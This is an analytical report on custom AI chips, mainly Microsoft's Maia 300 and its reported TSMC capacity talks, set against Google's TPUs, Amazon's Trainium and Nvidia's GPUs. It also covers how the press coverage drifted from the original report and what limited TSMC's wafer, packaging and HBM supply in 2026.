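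Google says it has about 100 TPU customers. 黃 lists Anthropic, Apple, the trading firms Citadel Securities and Jump Trading, and the California Institute of Technology among them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects revenue from TPU systems to rise noticeably in 2027. *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다* (정, 2026) reported that Morgan Stanley forecast direct TPU sales of $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028. The 2027 figure equals about two-thirds of Google Cloud's current annualized revenue, so the forecast assumes extremely fast growth.

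정 also quoted Kurian as saying that TPUs offer 2.7 times the performance for the price in training and 80% more in inference. Kurian was probably comparing them with earlier TPUs, as he did on Alphabet's October earnings call. If so, the figures provide little evidence of the advantage over Nvidia.

Chen (2026), in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*, reported in August that Amazon's annual revenue rate from custom chips had passed $25 billion and was growing by more than 100% a year. This figure covers all the company's custom chips, including Graviton, a general-purpose processor. It is about a seventh of the $184 billion annual rate that Amazon (2026) reported three months later for its whole cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

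Kurian said that Google's TPU business was more than twice the size of the next-largest hyperscaler's. If he meant annual revenue and was comparing it with Amazon's, the TPU business would bring in more than $50 billion a year. But he may have counted something else, such as the value of TPUs that Google uses itself. Amazon's total also includes Graviton.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). That is about 2.25 million a year, or 300,000 every seven weeks. The figure probably includes Nvidia's GPUs as well as Trainium, so it is a better guide to the size of Amazon's data centers than to its chip production.

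Jassy argued on the same call that owning the chip gives AWS a structural cost advantage. Amazon calculated that Trainium and Graviton had saved customers more than $2 billion in the quarter, and said that customers' spending commitments for the two had grown more than twentyfold in a year (鲍, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, 2026). Amazon plans to sell Trainium for use outside its own data centers from late 2027 (TechSpot, *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers*, 2026).

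Google and Amazon can spread the fixed cost of designing a chip over their own use, cloud customers who rent the chips and, increasingly, customers who buy the hardware. Microsoft could spread Maia 200's design cost only over its own use.

### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the most important outside user of both Trainium and TPU chips. In August 2026, Bloomberg wrote that Anthropic had deals to use a million Trainium and TPU chips. This could mean a million in total or a million of each, and the companies' earlier announcements support the larger number. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. The same month, Amazon said it expected Claude to be running on more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of the year.

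Anthropic expanded both agreements in April 2026. It arranged for several gigawatts of TPU capacity with Google and Broadcom, starting in 2027. It also arranged for up to 5 gigawatts with Amazon and committed to spend more than $100 billion there over ten years. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, 5 gigawatts would power about 3.3 million chips. Anthropic's agreements therefore probably cover several million chips, although much of this capacity does not exist yet.

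Kuo wrote in November that new orders from Anthropic and OpenAI had let Google's suppliers forecast TPU shipments as far ahead as 2029. Anthropic also runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, so its engineers already maintain software for three kinds of accelerator. That experience would make it easier for them to adopt Maia.

### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI is developing a chip with Broadcom. The two companies announced in October 2025 that they would deploy 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed accelerators, starting in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029. OpenAI also agreed in February 2026 to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity at AWS, and it continues to use Nvidia's GPUs.

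Meta's chips are called MTIA, short for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator. Meta first used them to rank and recommend posts and advertisements, which it does constantly for billions of users, enough work to justify a specialized chip. In March 2026 it presented four MTIA chips for the following two years, the later ones mainly for inference with generative models. Unlike Microsoft, Meta does not run a large public cloud, so it does not need to make chips that outside developers will want to rent.

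### Reasons to keep buying from Nvidia

Nvidia has spent almost twenty years developing CUDA, its software platform for programming GPUs. Developers have a very large collection of tested routines and can find engineers who already know how to use them. A cloud company has to rebuild much of this for its own chip, and the work continues with every new model. For a customer renting only 50 accelerators, a month spent adapting code could cost more than switching chips saves.

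A cloud company can rent a GPU to almost any customer, and if one leaves, another can take over the same machine with little preparation. A custom chip suits only customers willing to adapt their software. Google and Microsoft continue to install Nvidia's GPUs alongside their own chips, and secwatch.observer lists both clouds among the first to receive Vera Rubin, Nvidia's generation for 2026.

GPUs are also a safer choice if models change. Two or three years before a chip enters service, designers have to decide how much arithmetic, memory and networking capacity it will have. If developers then adopt a method that needs a different balance, a chip built closely around the old method loses more of its value than a general one. Google reduces this risk by making several kinds of TPU. It presented four new systems in 2026, some for training and some for inference, and Kurian conceded that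 one type of accelerator cannot meet every customer's needs.

Nvidia now releases a new generation or a major upgrade every year, which makes delays to a custom chip expensive. Suppose a chip designed to have 90% of the current GPU's speed arrives a year late, when Nvidia sells a GPU that is 50% faster for the same price. The chip then has only 60% of the new GPU's speed. In the earlier example, with hosting included, the number of chips needed to break even rises from 108,000 to a million. Maia 200's delay of at least six months in 2025 therefore created a financial problem in addition to the engineering one.

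Google has also had delays, despite its much longer experience. *Microsoft Maia 300 leads 2nm race* (Chang, 2026) reported in October that Google's next-generation TPU was late, and described yield problems with EMIB-T, an Intel packaging method that competes with TSMC's CoWoS. The research firm TrendForce had expected Google to use Intel's EMIB packaging for its 2027 TPU, so the delay and the yield problems may be connected. A delay would give Microsoft some time to catch up, but it would also give Google's customers more reason to buy GPUs.

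### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia responded on X in November 2025, after The Information reported that Meta was discussing buying Google's TPUs. It congratulated Google, said it still supplied the company, and described itself as a generation ahead of the industry. Nvidia mainly argued that its platform was more versatile because it ran every AI model and was available everywhere, while custom chips served particular software or tasks.

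Versatility is a strong argument for GPUs among a cloud company's outside customers, who run many different models, but a weaker one for the company's own services. Microsoft needs Maia to run only the models behind products such as Copilot, and it can keep buying GPUs for everything else. A slower chip, even one a generation behind Nvidia's, can still produce cheaper tokens if it costs enough less to buy and run.

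In 2024, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and then its chief executive, argued that competitors' chips would be too expensive even if they were free, because they cost so much more to run for the same work. In the break-even example, with hosting at $15,000 and a GPU price of $40,000, a free chip would be a bad deal only if it had less than 27% of the GPU's speed. That may be true of chips from some of Nvidia's weaker competitors, but hardly of one such as Google's current TPU. In 2025, Huang made the more modest argument that it makes no sense to build a chip that is worse than one you can buy, but this leaves out the price Nvidia charges.

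Nvidia has also responded with new products. In December 2025 it licensed technology from Groq, a startup whose inference chips store model weights in SRAM instead of HBM. The deal suggests that Nvidia itself saw an advantage in specialized inference hardware.

Huang has since stepped down. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's roadmap was on track (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). Quarterly data center revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $107.6 billion, so the growth of TPU and Trainium had not yet reduced Nvidia's sales. But in July Jassy had said that Amazon would be unable to meet all its demand in 2026 and probably in 2027 (Millward, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*, 2026). During such a shortage, a cloud company can use every custom chip it gets and still buy as many GPUs as before.

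## The August 2026 report of talks with TSMC

By the summer of 2026, Techzine's *Microsoft's Azure Maia chief on the complex future of AI compute* had already named Maia 300 as the successor to Maia 200, with Maia 400 to follow. Outsiders did not know when Maia 300 would arrive or how many Microsoft wanted to make. The Information reported on both on Monday, 10 August, citing two unnamed people with direct knowledge of Microsoft's plans.

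Both people said Microsoft planned to increase production significantly in 2027, partly to persuade large cloud customers such as Anthropic to use the chip. One of them said Microsoft would present Maia 300 in the autumn, possibly as early as September. The other said Microsoft had been in talks with TSMC over capacity for more than 300,000 chips to be delivered in 2027. The same person said Microsoft ultimately wanted capacity for more than a million, although component supplies and the continuing negotiations with TSMC might limit that number.

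Both numbers therefore come from a single person. The Information did not say whether that person worked for Microsoft, TSMC or another company. It also gave no date for the million chips and did not say how close the two sides were to an agreement.

Microsoft may have wanted a million chips in 2027 and found that TSMC could supply only about 300,000. Or it may have planned on 300,000 in the first year and a million in total over several years. The word "ultimately" points to the second reading, but the warning about supply suggests that Microsoft would have taken more chips in 2027 if they had been available.

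The Information's record on Maia is a reason to take the report seriously. It correctly reported the delay of Maia 200 and later an autumn presentation for Maia 300. But that record is little evidence for the volume, which came from the other source.

The article also described why Microsoft wanted its own chips. In a 2022 email that later appeared in court documents, Satya Nadella complained that Microsoft was "a very thin layer on top of Nvidia" and that one of its units would lose $4 billion the following year. A person familiar with the matter told The Information that Nadella was referring to the cost of running OpenAI's models on Azure.

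If no large customer adopted Maia 300, Microsoft planned to move more of its own AI work onto the chip and keep renting Nvidia's GPUs to Azure customers. This fallback makes a large purchase less risky, as long as Microsoft's own products need that much computing power and run well on Maia. One of the two sources said that Maia 300 had performed better than Maia 200 in Microsoft's internal assessments.

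### Microsoft's statement

Andrew Wall, the general manager of Azure Maia, declined to give production volumes in a statement to The Information but said that "the figures reported don't reflect the scale of our program". Microsoft expected its Maia deployments to support "AI workload demand measured in gigawatts". The Taiwanese investment magazine 理財周刊 reported in *擺脫輝達綁定 微軟自研晶片大擴產 台灣IC設計吃到紅利 創意 世芯-KY 聯手大漲* (2026) that Barron's received a response with the same content. Both outlets were probably quoting one prepared statement, so the response to Barron's is not further confirmation.

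Wall neither confirmed nor denied the talks with TSMC. "The figures reported" could refer to the 300,000 chips, the million, or the tens of thousands of Maia 200 chips that The Information said Microsoft had already made. Wall did not say whether the figures were too high or too low.

Wall's remark about gigawatts suggests they were too low. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the allowance used earlier for Anthropic's accelerators, 300,000 chips would draw 450 megawatts, and two gigawatts would power about 1.3 million. The remark therefore fits the larger number better, but it gave no time frame and covered Maia deployments in general, so it could describe several generations of the chip over many years.

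Reuters quoted Wall without the sentence about gigawatts. A reader who saw only that version could easily conclude that Microsoft considered the numbers exaggerated. Brandsit, a Polish technology site, wrote that Microsoft had "disputed" the production figures. 台灣產經新聞網's *微軟自研AI晶片Maia 300擴產 傳台積電奪逾30萬顆大單* (2026), a Taiwanese news roundup, paraphrased Wall as saying that the figures did not "fully" reflect the scale of the overall plan, which makes them sound too low. Wall's original wording allows both interpretations.

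Reuters could not reach TSMC for comment outside business hours, and The Information's article contains no response from the company. It was night in Taiwan when the story spread, and TSMC rarely discusses individual customers, so the lack of comment is not evidence for or against the report.

### Errors in later coverage

Reuters and Bloomberg attributed the 300,000-chip figure to The Information and cited no sources of their own. The many articles that followed therefore did not make the figure more certain, although some presented it as more definite.

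The Next Web's *Microsoft is ordering 300,000+ Maia 300 AI chips from TSMC* (2026) is the clearest example. It first describes discussions about capacity, as The Information did, but later refers to a "300,000-unit order", which is a much firmer commitment than talks.

Business Standard ran Bloomberg's accurate story under a headline in which Microsoft "targets 300,000 units in 2027". The headline makes the number seem more settled than it was. It may also understate what Microsoft wanted, because the only goal The Information's source described was more than a million chips.

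The Next Web also quoted a Microsoft manager as saying "gigawatts' worth" of chips, but the phrase was The Information's paraphrase. Wall had talked about the demand that Maia deployments would support and had not promised a particular number of chips.

The date changed in a similar way. The Information had reported that Microsoft planned to present the chip in the autumn, "potentially as soon as next month", but Reuters wrote in its headline that Microsoft planned to unveil it in September. TrendForce also gave September in its headline, *Microsoft Eyes Maia 300 Launch in Sep., Reportedly Seeks 300K TSMC Capacity* (2026). Microsoft presented Maia 300 on 12 October, so anyone who remembered only the headlines could have assumed that the chip was late again.

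Taiwanese commentary named a manufacturing process, which The Information had not done. 理財周刊 wrote that Microsoft had placed a large order and that TSMC had exclusively secured the production on N3 or N4, a process from the older 5-nanometer generation. 台灣產經新聞網 also assumed N3 and estimated that the chips would add substantially to demand for it. N3 was a natural guess because TSMC makes Maia 200 on it, but it was wrong for the main computing chiplets, which use 2-nanometer technology, as 自由時報's *微軟推新一代AI晶片Maia 300 部分採台積電2奈米製程* (2026) reported in October.

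台灣產經新聞網 made a less obvious mistake about the sources. It attributed the goal of a million chips to "another" informant, which suggests that two people had independently described Microsoft's volume plans. In The Information's article, the same person mentioned the goal and described the talks over 300,000 chips.

### Share prices

Microsoft's shares were up about 1.3% at 9:48 a.m. in New York on the day of the report, according to Business Standard. They were later up 1.67%, at $508.34, according to a Benzinga story in cnyes' *微軟股價上漲2%*. At that point the Nasdaq was down 0.25% and the S&P 500 was almost unchanged.

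It is hard to say how much of the 1.67% rise in Microsoft's share price was due to the Maia report. Benzinga also credited investors' continued interest in large software companies, and the share price was already more than 17% above its average for the previous 20 trading days. Microsoft has about 7.4 billion shares, so the rise added roughly $60 billion to its market value. In the earlier break-even example, 300,000 custom chips that matched a GPU's speed would save $7.2 billion, before subtracting the cost of the design. Investors would have had to expect much larger volumes in later years for the report to explain the whole rise.

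Benzinga also listed price targets of $600 to $690 from three firms. The targets were issued between 30 July and 5 August, so they were not a response to the news.

Taiwan's stock market rose slightly on 11 August, its first session after the report. Dealers attributed the rise to bargain hunting in electronic components, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares end slightly higher after recovering from earlier losses* (2026). TSMC's shares rose NT$20 the next day to close at NT$2,415 (三立新聞網, *台股收盤／台積電漲20元撐盤！台股上漲397點 CPO、矽晶圓跌深反彈*) and another NT$20 on 13 August (陳, 2026, *台股收漲503點站上46K 台積電漲20元至2435*). They fell NT$40 on 14 August, returning to their 11 August close (三立新聞網, *台股收盤／台積電跌40元拖累！台股收黑210點 4萬6關卡沒守住*).

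A weak reaction makes sense given TSMC's size. Even if one wafer were enough for only ten Maia 300 processors, 300,000 of them would need 30,000 wafers, less than 0.2% of TSMC's total capacity in 2025. The share of revenue would be higher, because wafers from the newest processes sell for far more than average, but it would still be small.

Smaller suppliers had more to gain, and 理財周刊 reported that shares in Global Unichip (GUC) and Alchip had jumped. These Taiwanese companies help customers turn a chip's architecture into a layout that TSMC can manufacture, and sometimes manage production. The magazine described GUC as a long-term partner on Maia and on Cobalt, Microsoft's general-purpose processor. It associated Alchip mainly with Amazon, so investors who bought Alchip were probably betting on custom chips in general.

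GUC rose again on 26 August, this time by the daily limit of 10%, to a record NT$6,125. *創意獲外資點名手握3大CSP訂單 飆漲停刷6125元新天價* (高, 2026) linked the jump to a note from an unnamed US brokerage. The brokerage expected Microsoft's demand for GUC's services to more than double in 2027 and to bring in at least $250 million. It also expected growth from a Google project and possible work for Meta.

The note provides little support for the reported Maia 300 volume. It named two Microsoft products, Maia 200 and Cobalt 200, and Cobalt may account for much of the expected growth. Microsoft had said in early August that customers including OpenAI and Adobe were using Cobalt in more than 25 data centers, compared with two for Maia 200.

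In October, two days after Microsoft presented the new chip, *微軟自研Maia晶片 台積電、聯發科為何也能分杯羹？* (蘇, 2026) summarized recommendations from Cathay, a Taiwanese financial group. Cathay discussed GUC under the heading of Microsoft and Maia, but attributed GUC's growth to a Google processor and chips for xAI, the developer of the Grok models, rather than Maia.

台灣產經新聞網 named the US chip designer Marvell as another beneficiary because of its work with Microsoft. It suggested watching the Taiwanese packaging and testing companies ASE and KYEC for new orders between late 2026 and early 2027. Such orders would be better evidence of a production increase than the August share prices, although suppliers seldom name their customers.

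### What analysts made of it

Jim Hines, a research director at the market research firm IDC, saw the reported talks as part of a broader move toward vertical integration, in which cloud companies take control of more of the technology they depend on. In comments carried by 理財周刊 and 台灣產經新聞網, he cited rising costs, limited electricity and constrained supply. These pressures reasonably explain why Microsoft designs chips, but they are not evidence for or against the 300,000 figure.

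TrendForce compared the reported volume with Google's, citing Morgan Stanley estimates that Google could make more than 3 million TPUs in 2026 and as many as 5 million in 2027. 300,000 Maia chips would equal 6% of the 2027 estimate, and a million would equal 20%. Chip counts are a rough measure because one accelerator can do much more work than another, but chip size alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The Information had made the same comparison, and its report described a large increase for Microsoft that would still leave it far behind Google.

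Barchart's *Microsoft's Maia 300 Chip Targets Nvidia's AI Dominance*, a commentary for investors, argued that the important test was whether customers with a free choice would pick Maia over Nvidia's GPUs, and that internal use would do nothing for Microsoft's financial results. The test is sound, because outside customers would show that Maia can compete on more than Microsoft's own software. But the claim about internal use is too strong. If Maia runs Copilot more cheaply, Microsoft's costs fall, and Azure can rent the GPUs that Copilot no longer needs to other customers.

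## What limited supply at TSMC and its suppliers in 2026

The Information reported in August that component supplies might keep Microsoft below a million Maia 300 chips. In 2026 TSMC could not make enough wafers on its newest processes or package enough chips, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was also scarce. A company needs the wafers, the packaging and the memory to get any finished accelerators.

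A company that secures wafers for 100,000 processors, packaging for 80,000 and memory for 60,000 can build only 60,000 accelerators. It has also paid for the silicon for 40,000 more, which loses value in storage while competitors release faster chips. A shortage of cheaper parts can cause the same problem. On TSMC's July earnings call, C.C. Wei said that testing machines and power-management chips, which are made with processes many years old, were in short supply (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

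If an accelerator needs five scarce parts and each has a 90% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all five do is 59%, assuming the delays are unrelated. Nvidia can limit the effect of a delay by moving parts from one product to another, which a newcomer with a single product cannot do.

### 2-nanometer and 3-nanometer wafers

TSMC publishes revenue by process but not monthly wafer output. N2's share of wafer revenue rose from 3% in the second quarter of 2026 to 8% in the third, and N3's rose from 30% to 33%, according to the transcript of the October earnings call in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*. Total revenue also grew, from $40.2 billion to $46.7 billion, so N2 revenue roughly tripled.

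Wafer counts come from analysts and the press. Estimates published in 2025 put N2 at about 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and Taiwanese newspapers reported that Apple had reserved nearly half of the early output. Press reports in November 2025 described an increase in N3 from just over 100,000 wafers a month to 160,000, with about 35,000 for Nvidia. These figures are more than a year old, and TSMC has raised its spending since.

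Wei said in October that the annual capacity of the N2 family would more than double in 2027, but TSMC gave no starting point, so outsiders have to guess how many wafers that means. In the spring, TSMC had shown a chart that a Goldman Sachs analyst read as growth of about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, and by July Wei was saying that the number had risen.

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches the planned level, but it decided to build more fabs for N3 because of demand. The table below gives the dates from the October call. The last column adds four to eight months for wafer production, packaging and testing.

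| New 3-nanometer fab | Start of volume production | First finished accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 | mid-2027 to early 2028 |
| Arizona, second fab | third quarter of 2027 | late 2027 to spring 2028 |
| Tainan, additional fab | first half of 2028 | mid-2028 to early 2029 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 | mid-2028 or later |

Only the first of these fabs can contribute much to chips due in 2027. Until then, TSMC is converting 5-nanometer machines to N3, moving work between its N7, N5 and N3 lines, and trying to get more wafers out of existing fabs.

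Maia 300 needs wafers from both TSMC's 2-nanometer and 3-nanometer generations, so Microsoft faces two sets of competitors. For the 2-nanometer computing chiplets, it competes mainly with Apple and other early users such as AMD. For the 3-nanometer supporting chiplets, it competes with Amazon and with Nvidia, which makes its Vera Rubin GPUs on the same generation. Supply-chain sources quoted by Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, said that Amazon's chip subsidiary, Annapurna, was getting more 3-nanometer capacity because it had finished more AI chip designs.

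The size of the shortage is not publicly known. On the July call, a Deutsche Bank analyst said he and his colleagues assumed demand for 3-nanometer and newer wafers was 30% to 50% above supply. Wei declined to give a number but called the gap "very big". In October the company expected supply to be even tighter in 2027, as 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. In late November, DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) still described advanced capacity as short of demand.

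TSMC's spending supports its claim that demand is strong, though it has an interest in saying so. In July it raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and it kept it there in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Between 70% and 80% of the budget, or roughly $42 billion to $51 billion, goes to advanced processes. Wei said that machines had become more expensive, so some of the increase buys no extra capacity.

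For 2027, 张 gives forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, while TSMC said it was too early to give a number. TSMC says it takes more than five years to develop a process, build the capacity and reach high volume, so more spending does not quickly increase the supply of wafers. Equipment shortages may also slow TSMC's expansion. In July the company foresaw no bottlenecks, but by October it described equipment supply as tight.

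### Advanced packaging

In July, Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". Packaging, testing, mask making and some smaller items together receive 10% to 20% of the 2026 budget, or $6 billion to $13 billion. TSMC does not say how much of that is for packaging alone, and it moves money between wafer production and packaging as bottlenecks appear.

Estimates of CoWoS output, from analysts and the press, point to rapid growth:

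- **End of 2026:** about 130,000 wafers a month, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarizes an article in the Taiwanese publication TechNews.
- **2027:** at least 200,000 a month, which Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, describes as market talk.
- **2028:** 260,000 a month, which AsiaAI.FYI presents as TSMC's plan without quoting the company.

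A wafer here means a disc of interposers, and the number of accelerators it yields depends on package size. TSMC now produces packages of up to about 4,300 mm², five times the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once. A 300 mm wafer fits about 12 square interposers of this size. TSMC is also developing packages of nine and fourteen times the area printed at once, and only about five interposers of the nine-times size would fit on a wafer.

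The number of wafers can therefore grow faster than the number of accelerators. At 12 interposers per wafer, 130,000 wafers a month would carry about 1.6 million interposers, while 260,000 wafers with five each would carry 1.3 million. Each of the larger accelerators would do more work, but a customer that had counted on a certain number of packages would get fewer.

TSMC needs more buildings and machines to ease the shortage, because it has little to gain from reducing defects. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, put CoWoS yields above 98% in May. According to DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026), builders were working in shifts around the clock at almost all of TSMC's new plants. At the start of 2026, TSMC had also given suppliers a much larger forecast of the equipment it would need in 2027.

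In July 2026, equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to decide how to divide its orders among them, and the machines took at least seven to nine months to deliver. A machine ordered in August 2026 would arrive between March and May 2027, and TSMC would still have to install and test it. Much of the additional capacity for 2027 will probably become available in the second half of the year.

The most detailed public estimate of customers' shares is Morgan Stanley's from July 2025, which put 2026 demand at about a million CoWoS wafers. It expected Nvidia to account for about 60%, Broadcom 15%, AMD 11% and Marvell 5%. Marvell's share was for chips that it helps Amazon and Microsoft develop, so Microsoft's own part must have been very small. By August 2026, Morgan Stanley expected demand for processors that run AI agents to raise AMD's share in 2027 and lower Nvidia's (Yang, 2026, *TSMC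 packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). Nvidia could still get more wafers with a smaller share. For example, if output grew by half and Nvidia's share fell from 60% to 50%, it would get 25% more.

### HBM4

An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections to the processor, twice as many as HBM3E, and can deliver about 2 terabytes per second at the standard's basic speed. The memory maker stacks and bonds up to 16 memory chips and connects them with tiny vertical wires. If each chip in a 12-chip stack has a 99% chance of surviving this process, only about 89% of the stacks work.

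Every HBM stack has a base chip at the bottom that handles communication with the processor. Samsung makes its own, but SK Hynix has TSMC make the base chips for its HBM4. Memory supply therefore depends partly on TSMC, although SK Hynix's base chips use an older process that does not take up N2 or N3 capacity.

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron do not publish monthly HBM4 output. Estimates from around the end of 2025 put Samsung and SK Hynix at about 170,000 wafers a month each for all generations of HBM, and Micron at much less. Korean newspapers reported that Samsung wanted to reach 250,000 by the end of 2026. The research firm Counterpoint expected SK Hynix to supply 54% of the HBM4 sold in 2026, Samsung 28% and Micron 18%. Nvidia is the largest buyer, and each of its Rubin GPUs carries 288 GB of HBM4.

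Large buyers had reserved high-bandwidth memory (HBM) early. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had sold all the memory it would make in 2026. In December, Micron said it had agreed prices and volumes for its entire 2026 supply of HBM, including HBM4. A company that wanted large quantities for a new chip had to wait until 2027, when Micron planned to start producing wafers at a new plant in Idaho.

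Memory makers also have to divide their wafers between HBM and ordinary server memory. HBM uses about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte, so high prices for ordinary memory reduce the incentive to make more HBM. In July 2026, Wei told investors he was "really jealous" of a memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with TSMC's 67.7%. That margin covers more than HBM4, but a memory company could hardly earn it unless buyers were competing for limited supply.

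### How TSMC decides who gets capacity

TSMC starts with its customers' forecasts but checks them against its own view of the market. Wei said in July that he believed every customer, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because chief executives are paid to be aggressive. If ten companies each expect to win 20% of the same market, their forecasts add up to twice its size.

TSMC also checks whether customers can use the chips. By July, it was tracking the progress of AI data centers, including their buildings, locations and racks, to avoid supplying chips that would end up in storage. By October, it had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supply in the United States. It also looks at the cloud companies' finances, according to 박.

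These checks probably help Microsoft, which has the money and is adding data centers quickly. But Maia 200 was delayed, so TSMC has reason to doubt that the next chip will be ready when its wafers are. Apple or Nvidia would have used any capacity left idle.

Customers can make a forecast more credible by paying in advance. They may lose some of that money if they cancel, so they have a reason not to ask for more than they need. A long-term agreement can do the same by fixing volumes over several years, often with a penalty for taking less. Microsoft could easily afford either, but so could most of its competitors.

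TSMC does not sell scarce wafers to the highest bidder. Suppose an N2 wafer costs $30,000, a price often reported in the press, and contains 100 good chiplets. An accelerator with two of them would contain $600 of N2 silicon. Doubling the wafer price would add $600 to a product that may be worth $40,000, so many AI companies would rather pay double than go without. The maker of an $800 phone would find a large increase much harder to absorb.

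Wei said that TSMC would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers could not survive it. TSMC's prices do rise, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes one possible increase. But as long as prices stay below what AI companies would pay, TSMC has to ration capacity by something other than price, and a newcomer can't simply outbid Nvidia.

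A customer's size and history with TSMC matter more. In 2024, one customer accounted for 22% of TSMC's revenue and another for 12%. TSMC does not name them in its annual report, but analysts generally assume they were Apple and Nvidia. According to Chen's September article, these two companies still dominated TSMC's advanced wafers and packaging. Large customers can fill a new fab for years. Apple also tends to use new processes first, which gives TSMC a high-volume product on which to improve its yields.

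TSMC still has reasons to serve smaller customers. When an analyst asked in July whether it worried about depending on its five largest customers, Wei answered that many new companies were entering AI. Depending heavily on one buyer would also weaken TSMC's bargaining power, which it asserted more and more openly on its October call, according to supply-chain sources (Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*).

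Microsoft is one of Nvidia's largest customers, so some of the wafers TSMC makes for Nvidia become GPUs in Microsoft's data centers. If TSMC gave Maia capacity that would otherwise go to Nvidia, Microsoft might receive more Maia chips but fewer GPUs. It would save money but gain less computing power than the Maia order suggests. The same tradeoff applies to general-purpose processors. Wei said that TSMC works with customers to balance wafers among these processors, GPUs and custom accelerators, which all use the same advanced processes.

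### Maia's design-service firms and memory supplier

Press and brokerage reports are the main sources for the names of Maia's outside partners, and they disagree. 理財周刊 described Global Unichip (GUC) as Microsoft's long-term partner on Maia, while 台灣產經新聞網 gave that role to Marvell and expected the work to secure Marvell's design revenue into 2027. In December 2025, The Information reported that Microsoft was discussing future custom chips with Broadcom and might move work there from Marvell.

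All three reports could be correct. A chip company may use one partner for the circuits that carry data on and off the chip and another for physical layout or managing production. It may also change partners between generations. But the reports do not establish who worked on Maia 300.

The partner affects supply because it often buys the wafers and packaging from TSMC in its own name and sells finished chips to the cloud company. In that case, Microsoft would benefit from the partner's relationship with TSMC, which can be close (TSMC owns about a third of GUC), but would also compete with the partner's other customers. Maia's share of TSMC's capacity would be hard for outsiders to estimate, because analysts would count it under Marvell or GUC, as Morgan Stanley did in its CoWoS estimate.

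Korean newspapers reported in January 2026 that SK Hynix was the only supplier of HBM3E for Maia 200. The chip's 216 GB of memory equals six stacks of 36 GB each. With a single supplier, Microsoft has to test only one kind of memory with its processor, but a fault or delay at that supplier can stop production of the accelerator. The reports do not show that SK Hynix has reserved HBM4 for Microsoft, because they covered only Maia 200 and memory makers negotiate each generation separately.

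### Packaging outside TSMC

CoWoS has two main stages. The first attaches the processor chips and memory to the interposer wafer, and the second mounts each finished piece on a substrate, the small board that connects the package to the server. TSMC has long outsourced some of the second stage to specialist firms such as Taiwan's ASE. Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that these firms were expanding in July 2026. AsiaAI.FYI reported that Nvidia and the cloud companies were also turning to Amkor, an American packaging firm, and UMC, a Taiwanese foundry. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, described work similarly shifting to testing companies and to factories outside Taiwan.

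Outside packaging firms can relieve the shortage, but not quickly. They need many of the same machines as TSMC and wait just as long for delivery, and customers have to test a new packaging line for months before using it for expensive parts. More packaging also doesn't help a company that lacks wafers or memory. Wei said he welcomed other packaging suppliers because they would help TSMC sell more wafers.

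Intel's EMIB is the best-known alternative to CoWoS. It embeds small pieces of silicon in the substrate where neighboring chips meet, so it does not need an interposer under the whole package. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through these pieces, which help supply power to HBM4. EMIB wastes less silicon on very large packages and does not depend on TSMC's packaging lines.

The yield problems that Chang reported in October could cancel out these advantages. If the chips and memory in one package cost $10,000 and a faulty package is a total loss, failures add about $200 to the cost of each good accelerator at a 98% yield, $1,100 at 90% and $2,500 at 80%. When parts are scarce, the lost accelerators may matter more than the added cost, because every failed package also uses up HBM that the buyer cannot quickly replace.

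Changing packaging methods late is difficult because engineers arrange a chip's connections for a particular package. A company that chose EMIB-T therefore cannot simply send the same chips to TSMC if Intel's yields are poor. On the October call, an analyst asked whether TSMC would take over if a competitor could not deliver. Wei gave no direct answer and said getting customers' products to market was the first priority. With CoWoS capacity already full, TSMC could probably help such a customer only by making others wait.

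Microsoft said in February 2024 that it would have a chip made on Intel's 18A process, and the website SemiAccurate reported in October 2025 that it was a Maia chip. But TSMC makes both Maia 200 and the main chiplets of Maia 300. Wei said in July that a customer needs about five years to learn a foundry's process, test it and reach high volume. A new design on a process already in production takes less time, but Intel could hardly have replaced any N2 wafers that Microsoft couldn't get from TSMC in 2027.

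### TSMC's plants and partnerships in the United States

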